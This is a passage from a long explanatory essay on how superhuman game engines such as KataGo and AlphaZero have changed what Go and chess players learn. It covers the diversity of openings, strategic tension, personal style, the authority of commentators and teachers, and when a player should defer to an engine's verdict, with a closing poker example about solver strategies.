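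Players may have carried a little of what they learned from engines into positions they could not have prepared, although some of those moves still belong to corner sequences, which can be memorized. Choi and colleagues think engines helped most in the opening because players faced the most uncertainty there and had relied on rules of thumb. Memorization explains the smaller gains later in the game at least as well.

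### Why points taught more than percentages

KataGo's estimate of the score, which earlier engines lacked, gave players a better way to correct their own judgment.

Go players already judge positions by counting territory. If a player believes Black is five points ahead and KataGo puts the lead at two, the player can look around the board for the missing three points. KataGo also predicts who will own each point on the board, according to reporting by Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review, reproduced in Griffin (2026), *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. That prediction helps the player see which corner or group they have misjudged, which they could not learn from a fall in win probability from 62% to 51%.

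Once one side is far ahead, a mistake barely changes the win rate, so someone who reviews a game by looking for the largest drops in winning chances may miss a serious misjudgment. If mistakes are measured in points of territory instead, a three-point loss counts the same at any stage of the game.

Players can also compare a lead in points with the size of their usual mistakes, whereas the engine calculates its percentage as if both sides played at its own level.

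All of this gives players quick, specific feedback on their own estimates, but no reason for the engine's choice. They can use the feedback to improve their judgment without finding a rule.

### Following moves without a reason

Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, learned the game from her father, also a professional. When engines arrived, she found that much of her intuition was wrong, and she needed time to abandon it. She says she still does not understand all of KataGo's moves, and that studying them is less about reasoning than about "developing a gut feeling, an intuition."

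Shin Jin-seo studies KataGo every morning and says he constantly asks why it chose a move. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, 37.5% of his moves matched an engine's choice, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. These figures don't measure how many of the matching moves he understood.

Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks that even the top players can imitate the engines' moves but have not found the general principles behind them or drawn a new theory of the game from them. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied how AlphaGo Zero represents Go concepts, also believes that players have learned only a small part of what they could.

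Players have at least learned which of their old principles were too strict. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a move placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Teachers had told generations of players to use this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, as saying that players now consider such a move reasonable. He also says that AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days without human games, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences and then replaced some with its own. Professionals now study these new sequences.

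In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse draws a broader lesson from the engine, which is that players can stop any pattern early. He says they had expected to copy its new patterns instead. At any point in a corner sequence, the better move may be somewhere else, depending on the rest of the board. A player who knows this can start several standard sequences, leave them unfinished and choose their order so that the opponent's usual replies no longer fit together.

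This principle would help with the altered positions in the test above, but it does not tell the player when to stop. That depends on what each unfinished corner is worth compared with the rest of the board, which the player has to judge. Nam and Morse may therefore both be right: players have learned from engines to distrust fixed rules, but have not learned equally simple ones to replace them.

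Even memorizing moves is difficult. The huge corner sequence that Shin used to beat KataGo in the second game of their 2026 match has been available for study for years, but Morse says professionals still make many errors when they play it against each other. Players who understand why each move works are more likely to recover if they forget a move or their opponent deviates from the sequence.

A player who can't explain a move may still understand it. Professionals relied on intuition before engines existed, and much of it was just as hard to put into words. If Kim's new gut feeling gives her better estimates on boards she has never seen, she has learned something real, but interviews can't show whether it does. tuesdaybornwhale, who doubts that professionals have improved overall, knows individual players who have clearly learned from engines, but does not yet know what separates them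 from those who haven't. tuesdaybornwhale also describes having to resist the temptation to stop thinking whenever the engine is on.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing whether experts can learn an engine's ideas and not just its moves. The researchers searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for ideas that human players did not already have.

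When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, which they called *v*. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen with a weaker line that it had considered and rejected. They then solved this problem:

make |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … as small as possible, while *v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line) at each step

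The condition picks out a direction that is more strongly present in the chosen plan. Keeping the sum small forces most entries of *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

Most directions found this way would be useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a direction only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. They also trained another AI system on examples of the idea each direction represented and checked that it chose better moves in new ones. The surviving ideas had no names or verbal explanations. The researchers collected positions in which each idea was strongly present and used them as puzzles.

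Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. Next they saw AlphaZero's answers to those puzzles, with some of its calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages and puzzle totals imply these scores:

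| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One of the ideas is to improve the position of your own pieces while restricting your opponent's. A grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in each of the first four puzzles. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that would make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After seeing the answers, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new puzzles.

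The grandmaster did not learn another of AlphaZero's ideas, which was to stay behind in material in return for space and active pieces. After finding the right move in one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster missed its counterpart in a later one, rejecting a slow pawn advance because it let the opponent keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that chess players learn early to value material and a safe king, and that AlphaZero gives these less weight.

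The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them by remembering particular answers. But the total rose by only 11 puzzles, and one player accounted for five of those. If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance would produce a difference as large as 11 only a few percent of the time. Without that player, the rise is six, and chance would produce a difference that large about a fifth of the time.

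The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, so an easier second set could explain the improvement. The grandmasters may also have learned something simpler than the intended ideas, such as that the surprising, patient move was usually the answer. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The study did not test whether the ideas lasted or improved anyone's results in real games. It gives good reason to think that an engine's ideas can be taught through examples, but little indication of how much players could learn that way.

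### Who gained access to elite training

Before engines, ambitious Go players needed strong opponents and good teachers, most of whom were in a few cities and training groups. Anyone with a suitable computer can now study with KataGo for free. Nam argues that this has helped women in particular, because the best training took place in male circles that were hard for them to enter.

Kim Chae-young says engines also broke a psychological barrier. The top men used to seem invincible to her, but when she checked their games with an engine, she saw how often they made mistakes.

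Griffin's article supports the claim about women with two results. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim won in the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs, where she was the only woman. But exceptional players can succeed without any change in access. Choi was already South Korea's leading female player before AlphaGo. Rui Naiwei won the Guksu, one of the country's most prestigious open titles, in 2000, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals.

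A proper test would track the rating gap between women and men, or the number of women among the top few hundred players, from well before 2017 to the present. It would also account for changes in how many girls take up the game and how many tournaments admit them. The article gives no such figures, and Choi and colleagues compared players by age, country and skill but not by sex. Their finding that weaker professionals gained slightly more offers little support, because a difference of 49.3% against 44.8% would not move many people up the rankings.

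The best data on outsiders still come from chess. Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess computers helped players with few training opportunities, as the access argument predicts. In Go, where the engines reached almost everyone at once, young players made the clearest gains relative to others.

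## Whether play became more original

Players who all study with the same engine could become both stronger and more alike. Players and fans often complain that Go has lost its originality, but they may mean any of four things.

Novelty, which Shin and colleagues measured, is how much a game differs from earlier ones. Diversity is how much players differ from one another, measured by how evenly a community spreads its choices over the available options at one time. Personal style is whatever distinguishes one player's choices from another's. Creativity means coming up with a good idea oneself rather than taking it from a colleague or a computer.

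Novelty and diversity can move in opposite directions. Diversity researchers often turn the shares of different options into an "effective number":

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of games that use each opening. Suppose players use five openings equally often in one season, and most games follow known play until move 15. The next season, 80% of games begin with one of the five, which nobody has explored much, so games depart from known play at move 10.

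| | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each opening | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Effective number of openings | 5 | 2.2 |
| Move at which games leave the record | 15 | 10 |
| Novelty Index (60 minus that move) | 45 | 50 |

Novelty has risen, while diversity has fallen by more than half. If players instead revived twenty forgotten openings from old books and used them equally, diversity would jump and novelty would fall.

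A diverse community can also lack personal styles. If five players each stick to a different opening, the effective number of openings is five and a spectator can name the player from the first few moves. If all five rotate through all five openings, the effective number is still five, but a spectator can't tell from the opening who is playing.

Creativity is the hardest of the four to measure, because a game record shows the moves but not where the ideas came from. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), AlphaGo's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its famous shoulder hit against Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee said afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." A professional who plays a similar shoulder hit today may be playing just as well, but the idea is no longer original because AlphaGo played it ten years ago.

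### Four centuries of opening moves

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measures diversity over the longest period, using 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Go historians collected the records, and Beheim excluded handicap games and games involving superhuman programs.

Beheim classified each game by Black's first stone and White's reply, treating rotations and mirror images as the same opening. Of the 16,902 possible pairs, only 256 appear in the records, and eight account for 90% of the games. The effective number of openings over the whole collection is 11.1.

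More than half of the games date from after 2007, and a larger sample would make recent years look more diverse. Beheim therefore drew 100 games at random from each period, calculated the effective number, and averaged the results of 100 such draws.

To measure how fast openings were changing, Beheim used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between one period and the next. If an opening has share *p* in one year and *q* in the next, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

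divergence = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

The result is zero if every opening keeps the same share, and it grows as the shares change.

Diversity peaked long before computers. In the early 1930s young professionals, including Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, experimented with radically new openings, and in one period before 1945 the effective number reached 25.7. Most of those experiments disappeared after the Second World War. Diversity recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, then fell again as one pair of opening moves displaced many rarer ones. It reached a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012.

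Engines cannot have caused that decline, since no program in 2012 could beat a top professional on equal terms. Diversity rose moderately after superhuman programs arrived. The divergence jumped in 2018, but only by a small amount historically, and in the most recent years it has returned to its level before AlphaGo.

Beheim suggests that players became more alike because they became better connected. In the early 1980s the community was about half its present size and its openings were more varied. Beheim analysed who played whom and found that many small groups had given way to a few very large ones. A good idea, or a fashionable one, can spread through a large group before anyone has developed an alternative.

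One respected player could also end a fashion without any computer. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move in one opening, and it vanished from professional play soon afterwards, despite a respectable record of wins.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation over time. Online play, game databases and larger compensation for White arrived during the same decades, and the data can't separate their effects from those of a larger, more connected community.

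### What two moves can miss

Divergence compares each year with the one before, so it can be low in recent years even if players never went back to their old openings. Suppose opening A has 80% of games and opening B has 20%, then the shares reverse the next year and stay that way. The divergence is 0.19 in the year of the change and zero in the following year, although A never recovers. The effective number is 1.65 throughout, so it does not reflect the change.

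The first two moves may also stay the same while the moves after them change. Players used to think that invading a corner early gave up more than it gained, but they learned otherwise from engines. An early invasion comes after both players have placed their first stones, so a measure of only the first two moves doesn't capture it.

Beheim checked for this in moves three to five, which showed a similar burst of change followed by a return to normal. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of 1,000 games from each era by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one game into another. On a map of the results, the games played after AlphaGo formed no new clusters. But the map's two axes correspond largely to the first two moves, so players could replace most of their corner sequences without creating a new cluster.

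In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), who had earlier measured opening quality after the release of Leela, counted corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They recorded the first eight alternating moves in each corner, which gave them 80,952 sequences from 52,507 games.

For about fifteen years, the four most popular sequences had made up between 8% and 13% of the total. After the first superhuman program became public in 2017, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37%. The most popular sequence of the AI period had been almost unknown before and soon reached 18.7%.

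The researchers also added up the squared shares of all sequences, a standard measure of concentration in economics. This sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. One divided by the sum is another kind of effective number, which gives popular options more weight than Beheim's does. It fell from about 200 sequences to 20. So professionals, like the players in the example above, adopted new openings and became more alike.

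The strongest professionals converged the most. By 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better at working out why an unexplained sequence is good and how to continue from it. Top players may also just spend more time memorising.

The study had no comparison group without engines, but engines are by far the most likely cause, because the shares had been stable for so long and changed so soon after the release. The data end in 2021, too early to show whether the narrowing has lasted.

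Both studies can be right. Professionals still start games in the same few ways as before AlphaGo, and use them a little more evenly, but they then play far fewer corner sequences.

Players can converge on the same moves without copying. Beheim points out that AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still settled on many of the first moves that people already preferred. If some moves are better, strong players will tend to find them independently. That could explain why the main families of openings have survived, but it poorly explains how an eight-move sequence went from almost no corners to nearly a fifth of them within a few years.

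### How often players match the engine

Ke Jie told a Chinese news outlet in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful to watch." Michelle Kim reported this in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a February 2026 article for MIT Technology Review that Griffin reproduces. Many players also told her that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests.

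The Korean Baduk League's match rates, 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo and 28.5% on average, come from the same article. It does not say which engine the League used, how long the engine ran, or whether the League counted whole games. 羊城晚报 and Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* repeat Shin's figure without describing the method.

If the League counted every move, the figures are hard to reconcile with the players' description. In a game of 220 moves, each player makes 110, and an average professional would match the engine on about 31 of them. If the first 25 all matched, only six of the remaining 85 would, or 7%. That is implausibly low, because many later moves are forced and both the professional and the engine will find them. Players probably mean that in the opening they choose one of several moves the engine rates as good, or they are remembering the most repetitive games.

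Shin, who is famous for playing like an engine, would depart from the engine's first choice on about 69 of his 110 moves, only ten fewer than the average player.

A match rate also has to be compared with a figure from before AI, since earlier professionals would have matched an engine fairly often just by finding good moves. The rate does not measure diversity, because it compares players with an engine and not with one another. Two players could match the engine equally often and still reach completely different positions in their games.

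### More unsettled games

Play after the opening may have changed in a different way. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, a property called strategic tension. When tension is low, a player can settle one corner without worrying about the rest of the board, but when it is high, a single move may decide the fate of several groups.

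To calculate it, the researchers treat the board as a network. Its nodes are connected groups of stones and empty areas whose ownership is in doubt. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point and record how much KataGo's prediction of who will own the points around each node shifts, which they call Δ. After several such trials, they give each pair of linked nodes a weight:

weight = *F*(distance) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(*E*₁*E*₂) / 19

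*F* shrinks as the nodes get further apart. *E* depends on the size of a contested area or on how many empty points touch a group. Two nodes therefore have a strong link if they are close together and their fates tend to change together.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, and it measures how strongly a disturbance can spread through the network. Suppose there are six groups and every link has weight *w*. If the groups form three separate pairs, the tension is *w*. If every group is linked to every other, it is 5*w*. Both boards have six groups, but on the second a player can't deal with them one at a time.

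The researchers applied this to major professional tournaments from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. They added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. This total was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–19 and has since stayed above its earlier level. Engines playing at equal strength score about the same as today's professionals or slightly higher.

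General improvement doesn't explain the rise in tension. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get better, because beginners crowd their stones together and start fights they can't control. Today's professionals don't make these mistakes, yet their games have more tension than their predecessors' did.

The rise to this peak began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point to an earlier program, Crazy Stone, which dates from about 2006 and judged moves by simulating many games. This explanation is unconvincing because in 2008 the best programs needed a head start of seven or more stones to beat a professional, so professionals had little reason to adopt their style. Even the much stronger 2015 version of Crazy Stone brought professionals no measurable benefit.

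Something else was probably already changing the game, perhaps online practice or a different mix of players in the top tournaments, so some of the increase after 2016 may have happened without AlphaGo. The researchers fitted a straight line to all 47 years and found a significant upward trend, but this cannot separate AlphaGo's effect from that of the earlier change. They would need to project the earlier rise forward and see whether 2016–19 exceeds it. With four-year periods, there are only two points between 2008 and 2015, which is too few for a reliable projection.

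Professionals' play became more like the engines' in only some respects. Their games now contain more captures, as engine games do. But they also place stones slightly nearer to the previous move and more often in contact with the opponent's stones than professionals did before 2016, while the engines in the study's mixed computer tournaments do the opposite.

A whole community could adopt more complicated positions together, so higher tension does not necessarily mean more novel or diverse play. But it does leave players with more to decide after their memorised moves run out. The study's error rates fit this. In games that were still close, professionals almost never lost three or more points with a single move during the first 40 moves. They made such mistakes on 5–10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15% around move 180.

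### Where personal style survived

Choi and colleagues report that professionals now spend less of their time on corner sequences and more on the later game. If players still have recognisable styles, they are most likely to show there. Fans describe differences in style. Choi Jeong is nicknamed "Girl Wrestler" because she likes to fight, and Kim Chae-young is known for handling chaotic positions well.

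Reputations are weak evidence, because people who already know who is playing will find the style they expect. A better test is whether someone can identify players from unlabelled games. In 2021 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program to do this for online chess. Given 100 games by one player, it identified that player among thousands 98% of the time. Chess players had been using superhuman engines for more than a decade, so engines had not erased individual habits. But most of those players were amateurs, who copy engines less thoroughly than professionals do, and the program could use their favourite openings as clues. A test on professional Go would need to leave out the first 50 moves and compare games from before and after 2017.

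Shin Jin-seo credited his July 2026 victory over KataGo to playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* theorizes that Shin lost the first game by playing like the machine and won the other two by playing like a human.

The games do not fit that theory well. The same article says that Shin lost the first game after going back to his instincts. In the second game he relied on the huge corner sequence he knew from studying with KataGo. He may well have decided on his own to simplify the board and protect a lead, but he did so partly with moves he had learned from the engine.

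Much of what now looks like creativity in Go may consist of using known moves for a new purpose. Shin played an existing corner sequence because he saw that it would use up space in which KataGo could catch up. Looking up the individual moves in a database would not show that his purpose was new.

Engines can also rate good ideas poorly. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in 2016, came from a move that spectators called divine. According to 羊城晚报, AlphaGo then made elementary mistakes and had to resign. Later engines found a reply that would have refuted the move. Lee's idea was his own and it won the game, but it would score lower in a study that measured creativity by engine evaluation.

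### Chess without a fixed starting position

Chess players worried about memorised openings and too many draws long before they had engines. When Alexander Alekhine took the world title from José Raúl Capablanca in 1927, 25 of their 34 games ended in draws. In the unfinished 1984–85 match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, 40 of the 48 games were drawn.

Draw rates in world chess championships are weak evidence of whether play became more original. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games of their 2018 match, and many people blamed engine preparation. In the 2023 championship, eight of the 14 classical games were draws, and in 2024 nine of 14 were. A few matches between pairs of players cannot establish a trend in either direction, and a drawn game can still be full of original ideas.

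Engine preparation can push chess players towards variety. If both players know the engine's best line, they may well draw, so a player who wants to win has a reason to try a slightly worse move that the opponent hasn't studied. Go players have less reason to do this because White's compensation normally includes half a point, so somebody has to win even if both players repeat 50 familiar moves. Beheim cites research that found only incremental changes in chess openings since engines became superhuman, with no sudden change like the one in Go's corner sequences.

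The most radical remedy is to change the starting position. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, presented his version in 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. In Fischer Random chess, the pawns start on their usual squares, but chance decides the order of the pieces behind them. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, six squares left for the queen, and ten ways to place two knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks then have only one possible order:

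16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions

The idea spread slowly. FIDE, the international chess federation, first recognised a world championship in 2019, when Wesley So beat Carlsen in the final. Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner later founded a professional series called Freestyle Chess, which held tournaments in Germany, France and the United States in 2025. FIDE and the series' organisers then agreed to hold a joint world championship in February 2026. Most elite tournaments still use the ordinary starting position.

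Players usually learn the starting position only minutes before the game, so they cannot memorise a long opening for it. Someone who spent an hour on each position could study all 960 with an engine in 24 forty-hour weeks, but professionals spend years on the standard position.

Chess960 almost guarantees novelty by varying the starting position, so novelty in its games reveals little about the players. Most games reach a position not found in databases within a few moves because hardly anyone has played from that starting position before. Counting different openings would also be misleading. If tournaments used all 960 starting positions equally and everyone played the engine's first choice in each, a database would contain 960 different openings, even though players given the same position had all made the same moves. Researchers would have to compare games that began from the same position.

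Changing the starting position removes prepared moves, which leaves more room for personal style and creativity. A player who finds a good plan on move four has probably worked it out at the board, whereas in standard chess the same plan might have come from a computer file. But the players still learned what a good position looks like by studying with engines, and their games often come to resemble ordinary chess after fifteen or twenty moves.

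The seventeenth-century Chinese Go games in Beheim's collection all began with four stones on the same points. Players in Japan had dropped that rule and could begin anywhere, yet two ways of opening remained common there for hundreds of years.

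## Who decides what good play is

In 1996, professional Go players abandoned a popular eighth move because Go Seigen criticized it. He was one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, but by then he was in his early eighties and retired from tournaments. The move had a respectable win rate, and nobody had to follow his advice.

Beheim links this to prestige, arguing that players who can't work out whether a move is good copy people who probably know more. Beheim's earlier research also found that players choose moves partly for their popularity, even after allowing for results. A famous critic of a move may therefore need to persuade only a few people, since its falling popularity will discourage the rest.

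Before engines, a leading professional could easily have three kinds of authority. Epistemic authority, which Go Seigen had, means that others accept a player's judgment of what is correct. Institutional authority is the power to set a field's rules, admissions, prizes and standards, and in Go it belongs mainly to national associations. A teacher's authority rests on being able to explain why a move is good. Engines separated the first from the other two, because they judge moves better than any master but hold no office and, in Go and chess, usually give no reasons.

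If a professional condemned a popular move today, reputation alone would not stop others from playing it, because they would check the position with KataGo. Shin Jin-seo may come closest to an exception. Nate Morse says in Lantz's interview that Shin, in commentaries on his own world championship games, has sometimes called KataGo's recommendation an error and named a different move as correct. Morse doesn't mention whether other professionals then changed their play.

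### How the masters lost the last word

Korean players call the highest rank, 9-dan, "the one who entered the realm of gods." Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a Korean amateur's memoir of the AlphaGo match, says that professionals used to discuss how large a head start they would need against a perfect player. Most, including Go Seigen and Lee Sedol, thought two stones would be enough for a top player.

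The masters' guess was decent for people who had never seen anything close to perfect play. In 2026, Shin needed a two-stone handicap to beat a restricted KataGo, which may be up to a stone weaker than perfect play. The guess was probably off by about a stone for the best player, and by more for ordinary professionals.

Professionals did worse at predicting AlphaGo's strength. After studying its games against the European champion Fan Hui, they rated it at about 5-dan, and Lee thought the question was whether he would lose even one game. They may have been right about the version that played Fan, because DeepMind had five more months to improve the program before it met Lee. If so, they misjudged how fast it could improve.

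Professionals kept their authority for a time after Lee lost. In May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and then retired the program. The games came without evaluations or reasons, and Shin and colleagues describe heated debates among players about the purpose of the moves. For several months, professionals still decided how to interpret the games, until strong open-source engines arrived late that year and anyone could enter a position and get an evaluation.

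Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9-dan professional, had long helped at computer Go competitions when the Japanese program DeepZenGo won all seven of its games against him and two other professionals. "In the past, I advised computer Go programs; however, I am advised now instead," he says in *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018).

The way players judge joseki, the standard corner sequences, also changed. A joseki is supposed to leave both players with equal chances. Players used to test this by playing a sequence for years and dropping it if one side kept doing better. Now they can check an engine's estimate. Choi and colleagues found that the sequences popular since 2017 are more balanced than the old ones. But they measured balance with an engine, so the result partly shows that players have adopted the engine's standard of fairness.

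### Engine verdicts in commentary

Commentators used to be the only people who could tell an audience who was winning. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) examines how their job changed, using about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary from 2016 to 2025. In a sample of 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the engine's win-rate estimates was on screen 98% of the time.

Kwak also searched transcripts for sentences that named an AI system or referred to its output, such as a win rate or the "blue spot" that marks its preferred move. The figures for the channel BadukTV, with the last column calculated from the other two, are:

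| Period | Sentences about AI or its output | Share of these that name AI | Sentences naming AI, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016–2017 | 0.38% | 76% | 0.29% |
| 2018–20 | 1.35% | 45% | 0.60% |
| 2021–25 | 2.63% | 54% | 1.41% |

Kwak concludes that commentators have absorbed engine evaluations into ordinary speech and increasingly leave out the source. The figures only partly support this. Commentators now name AI in a smaller share of their remarks about its output, but they name it almost five times as often overall. A word count misses the stronger evidence for Kwak's conclusion. On some channels, the board shows the engine's preferred move, and the commentator points to it and says that this side looks good, so viewers cannot tell whether the judgment is the commentator's or the engine's.

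Commentators still explain the engine's numbers and judge whether a human could use them. One told viewers that a sequence of moves would raise a player's chances of winning to 55%, but that a human could not really play that way. Viewers mostly defer to the engine. In the live chats that Kwak sampled, one wrote, "The AI's judgment is the proof," while another decided that KataGo's reading was weak.

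In the sixth game of the 2018 world chess championship, a supercomputer showed that Fabiano Caruana had a forced win against Magnus Carlsen. It required him to move his knight to a square where it seemed trapped. Caruana missed it, and the game ended in a draw. To someone watching only the computer's evaluation, he had blundered. But former champion Garry Kasparov joked that officials would have asked for metal detectors if Caruana had found the winning moves, suggesting that such play would have looked like cheating.

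A shogi engine's evaluation of a move once changed when the engine ran for longer. In a 2020 title match against Akira Watanabe, the 17-year-old Sota Fujii made a quiet defensive move with a silver general. The developer of the engine Suisho reported that it did not rank the move among its top five after examining 400 million positions, but ranked it first after 600 million. Spectators who checked too soon would have seen an evaluation that made Fujii's move look like a mistake.

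### Teaching and review

Benjamin Teuber, a German Go player who later developed the game-review service AI Sensei, recalls in Go Magic's *How AI Changed Go Study* that before engines, he flew to Japan almost every Easter to study for three or four weeks. Strong players also reviewed their games together, and if they disagreed, the stronger player's opinion usually counted for more.

Engines took over much of the work of judging play within about two years. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes a university course that included Go. In early 2019 the instructor demonstrated engine analysis on a single dedicated computer. A year later, students routinely had their games analysed, and by late 2020 the server they played on analysed their games immediately.

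The Korean professional Hajin Lee wrote in 2020 that demand for professional teaching games and private lessons had plummeted as a result. This was her impression rather than a count of lessons. A Go teacher replying to her as antti (2020), in *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, found this plausible, especially for Asia, but thought students were making a mistake. An engine can point out a bad move and show a better one, but it doesn't explain why the other move is better or teach an idea that would prevent the next mistake.

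Engine moves are often hard to explain because the reasons for them are spread across the whole board. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think players learn most when they could have found the engine's idea, but it depended on one key move later in the sequence. More often, the player's move was reasonable and the engine's was slightly better for reasons that are hard to put into words.

A human teacher's explanation can also be wrong. Backgammon experts gave fluent reasons for their old opening plays until computer rollouts favoured different plays. Students can now check a teacher's verdict, though they can't check the reason behind it as easily, so teachers have to explain verdicts that computers now settle.

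Strong players can get something close to an explanation from an engine by experimenting. Morse might guess that a change in the move order will gain half a point, find that KataGo rates it three points worse, and revise his theory. He can do this because he already knows enough to form a theory. Weaker players most need explanations but are least able to get them this way. Morse says they tend to treat the engine as an answer sheet and have become far too confident that a move is "right."

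This advantage may not last. Dharna and colleagues note that AI models can now explain their actions in English. These explanations can replace a teacher's only if they help students play better in unfamiliar positions. A fluent explanation would not help if it had little to do with why the move worked.

### The case for deferring to an engine

The argument for accepting an engine's verdict goes like this:

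1. The engine reliably beats the best humans on equal terms.
2. It could not do this unless its evaluations were more accurate than theirs.
3. When a player and the engine disagree about a move, the player is therefore probably wrong.
4. The player should therefore choose the engine's move.

Nobody in Go or chess seriously disputes that engines beat human players. Engines must also be more accurate on average, since a program that often played bad moves would lose. They can still be unreliable in particular kinds of position, as KataGo was with encircling groups.

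An expert who disagrees with an engine is probably wrong, but will sometimes be right. Suppose an engine picks the better of two moves 95% of the time and a professional does so 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 23 of every 100 positions. The engine will be right in 19 of those and the professional in four, or about one in six disagreements.

A professional who has studied the engine's line and still disagrees deserves more weight than that. The professional can also test the objection by entering the rejected move and having the engine analyze the positions that follow. If the engine then rates the move higher, its first analysis was incomplete. Shin can therefore use KataGo to test his disagreements with it, whereas a player who doubted Go Seigen in 1996 had no comparable test.

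Many disagreements are also too small to matter. David Wu, KataGo's creator, commented under antti's post that engines often reject opening moves that turn out, once played, to be only a percentage point or two worse. He thinks a player who has studied such a move more thoroughly than the opponent may even benefit from playing it.

Wu's point also undermines the final step of the argument. An engine could correctly identify the best move against perfect play and still give a player bad advice, because a different move may be better for that player against a particular opponent.

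### What poker shows about the "best" move

Poker players study with solvers, programs that look for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Lantz points out that such a strategy can win much less money than one that takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes, so someone who plays "perfectly" against a drunk tourist is playing badly.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot. Anna is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Ben's hand beats only the worthless one, and he doesn't know which Anna has. She can bet 100 chips or show her cards without betting. If she bets, Ben can call by matching the 100 chips, or fold and give up the pot.

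A solver would tell Anna to bet with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones. One bet in three is then a bluff. Over three typical calls, Ben wins 200 chips once and loses 100 twice, so he does no better by calling than by folding. If *c* is the share of her bets that he calls, Anna's average winnings per hand are:

solver's strategy = ½(100 + 100*c*) + ¼(100 − 200*c*) = 75

never bluffing = ½(100 + 100*c*) = 50 + 50*c*

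| How often Ben calls | Solver's strategy | Never bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 |
| 80% | 75 | 90 |
| Never | 75 | 50 |

Never bluffing earns Anna 15 more chips per hand than the solver's strategy if Ben is a weak player who calls 80% of the time, but 25 fewer if he notices and starts folding to every bet. The solver's strategy protects her when she doesn't know her opponent, and she can do better only if she has read him correctly. In real poker, the solver's strategy also profits from some of a weak player's mistakes, though less than a strategy designed to exploit them.

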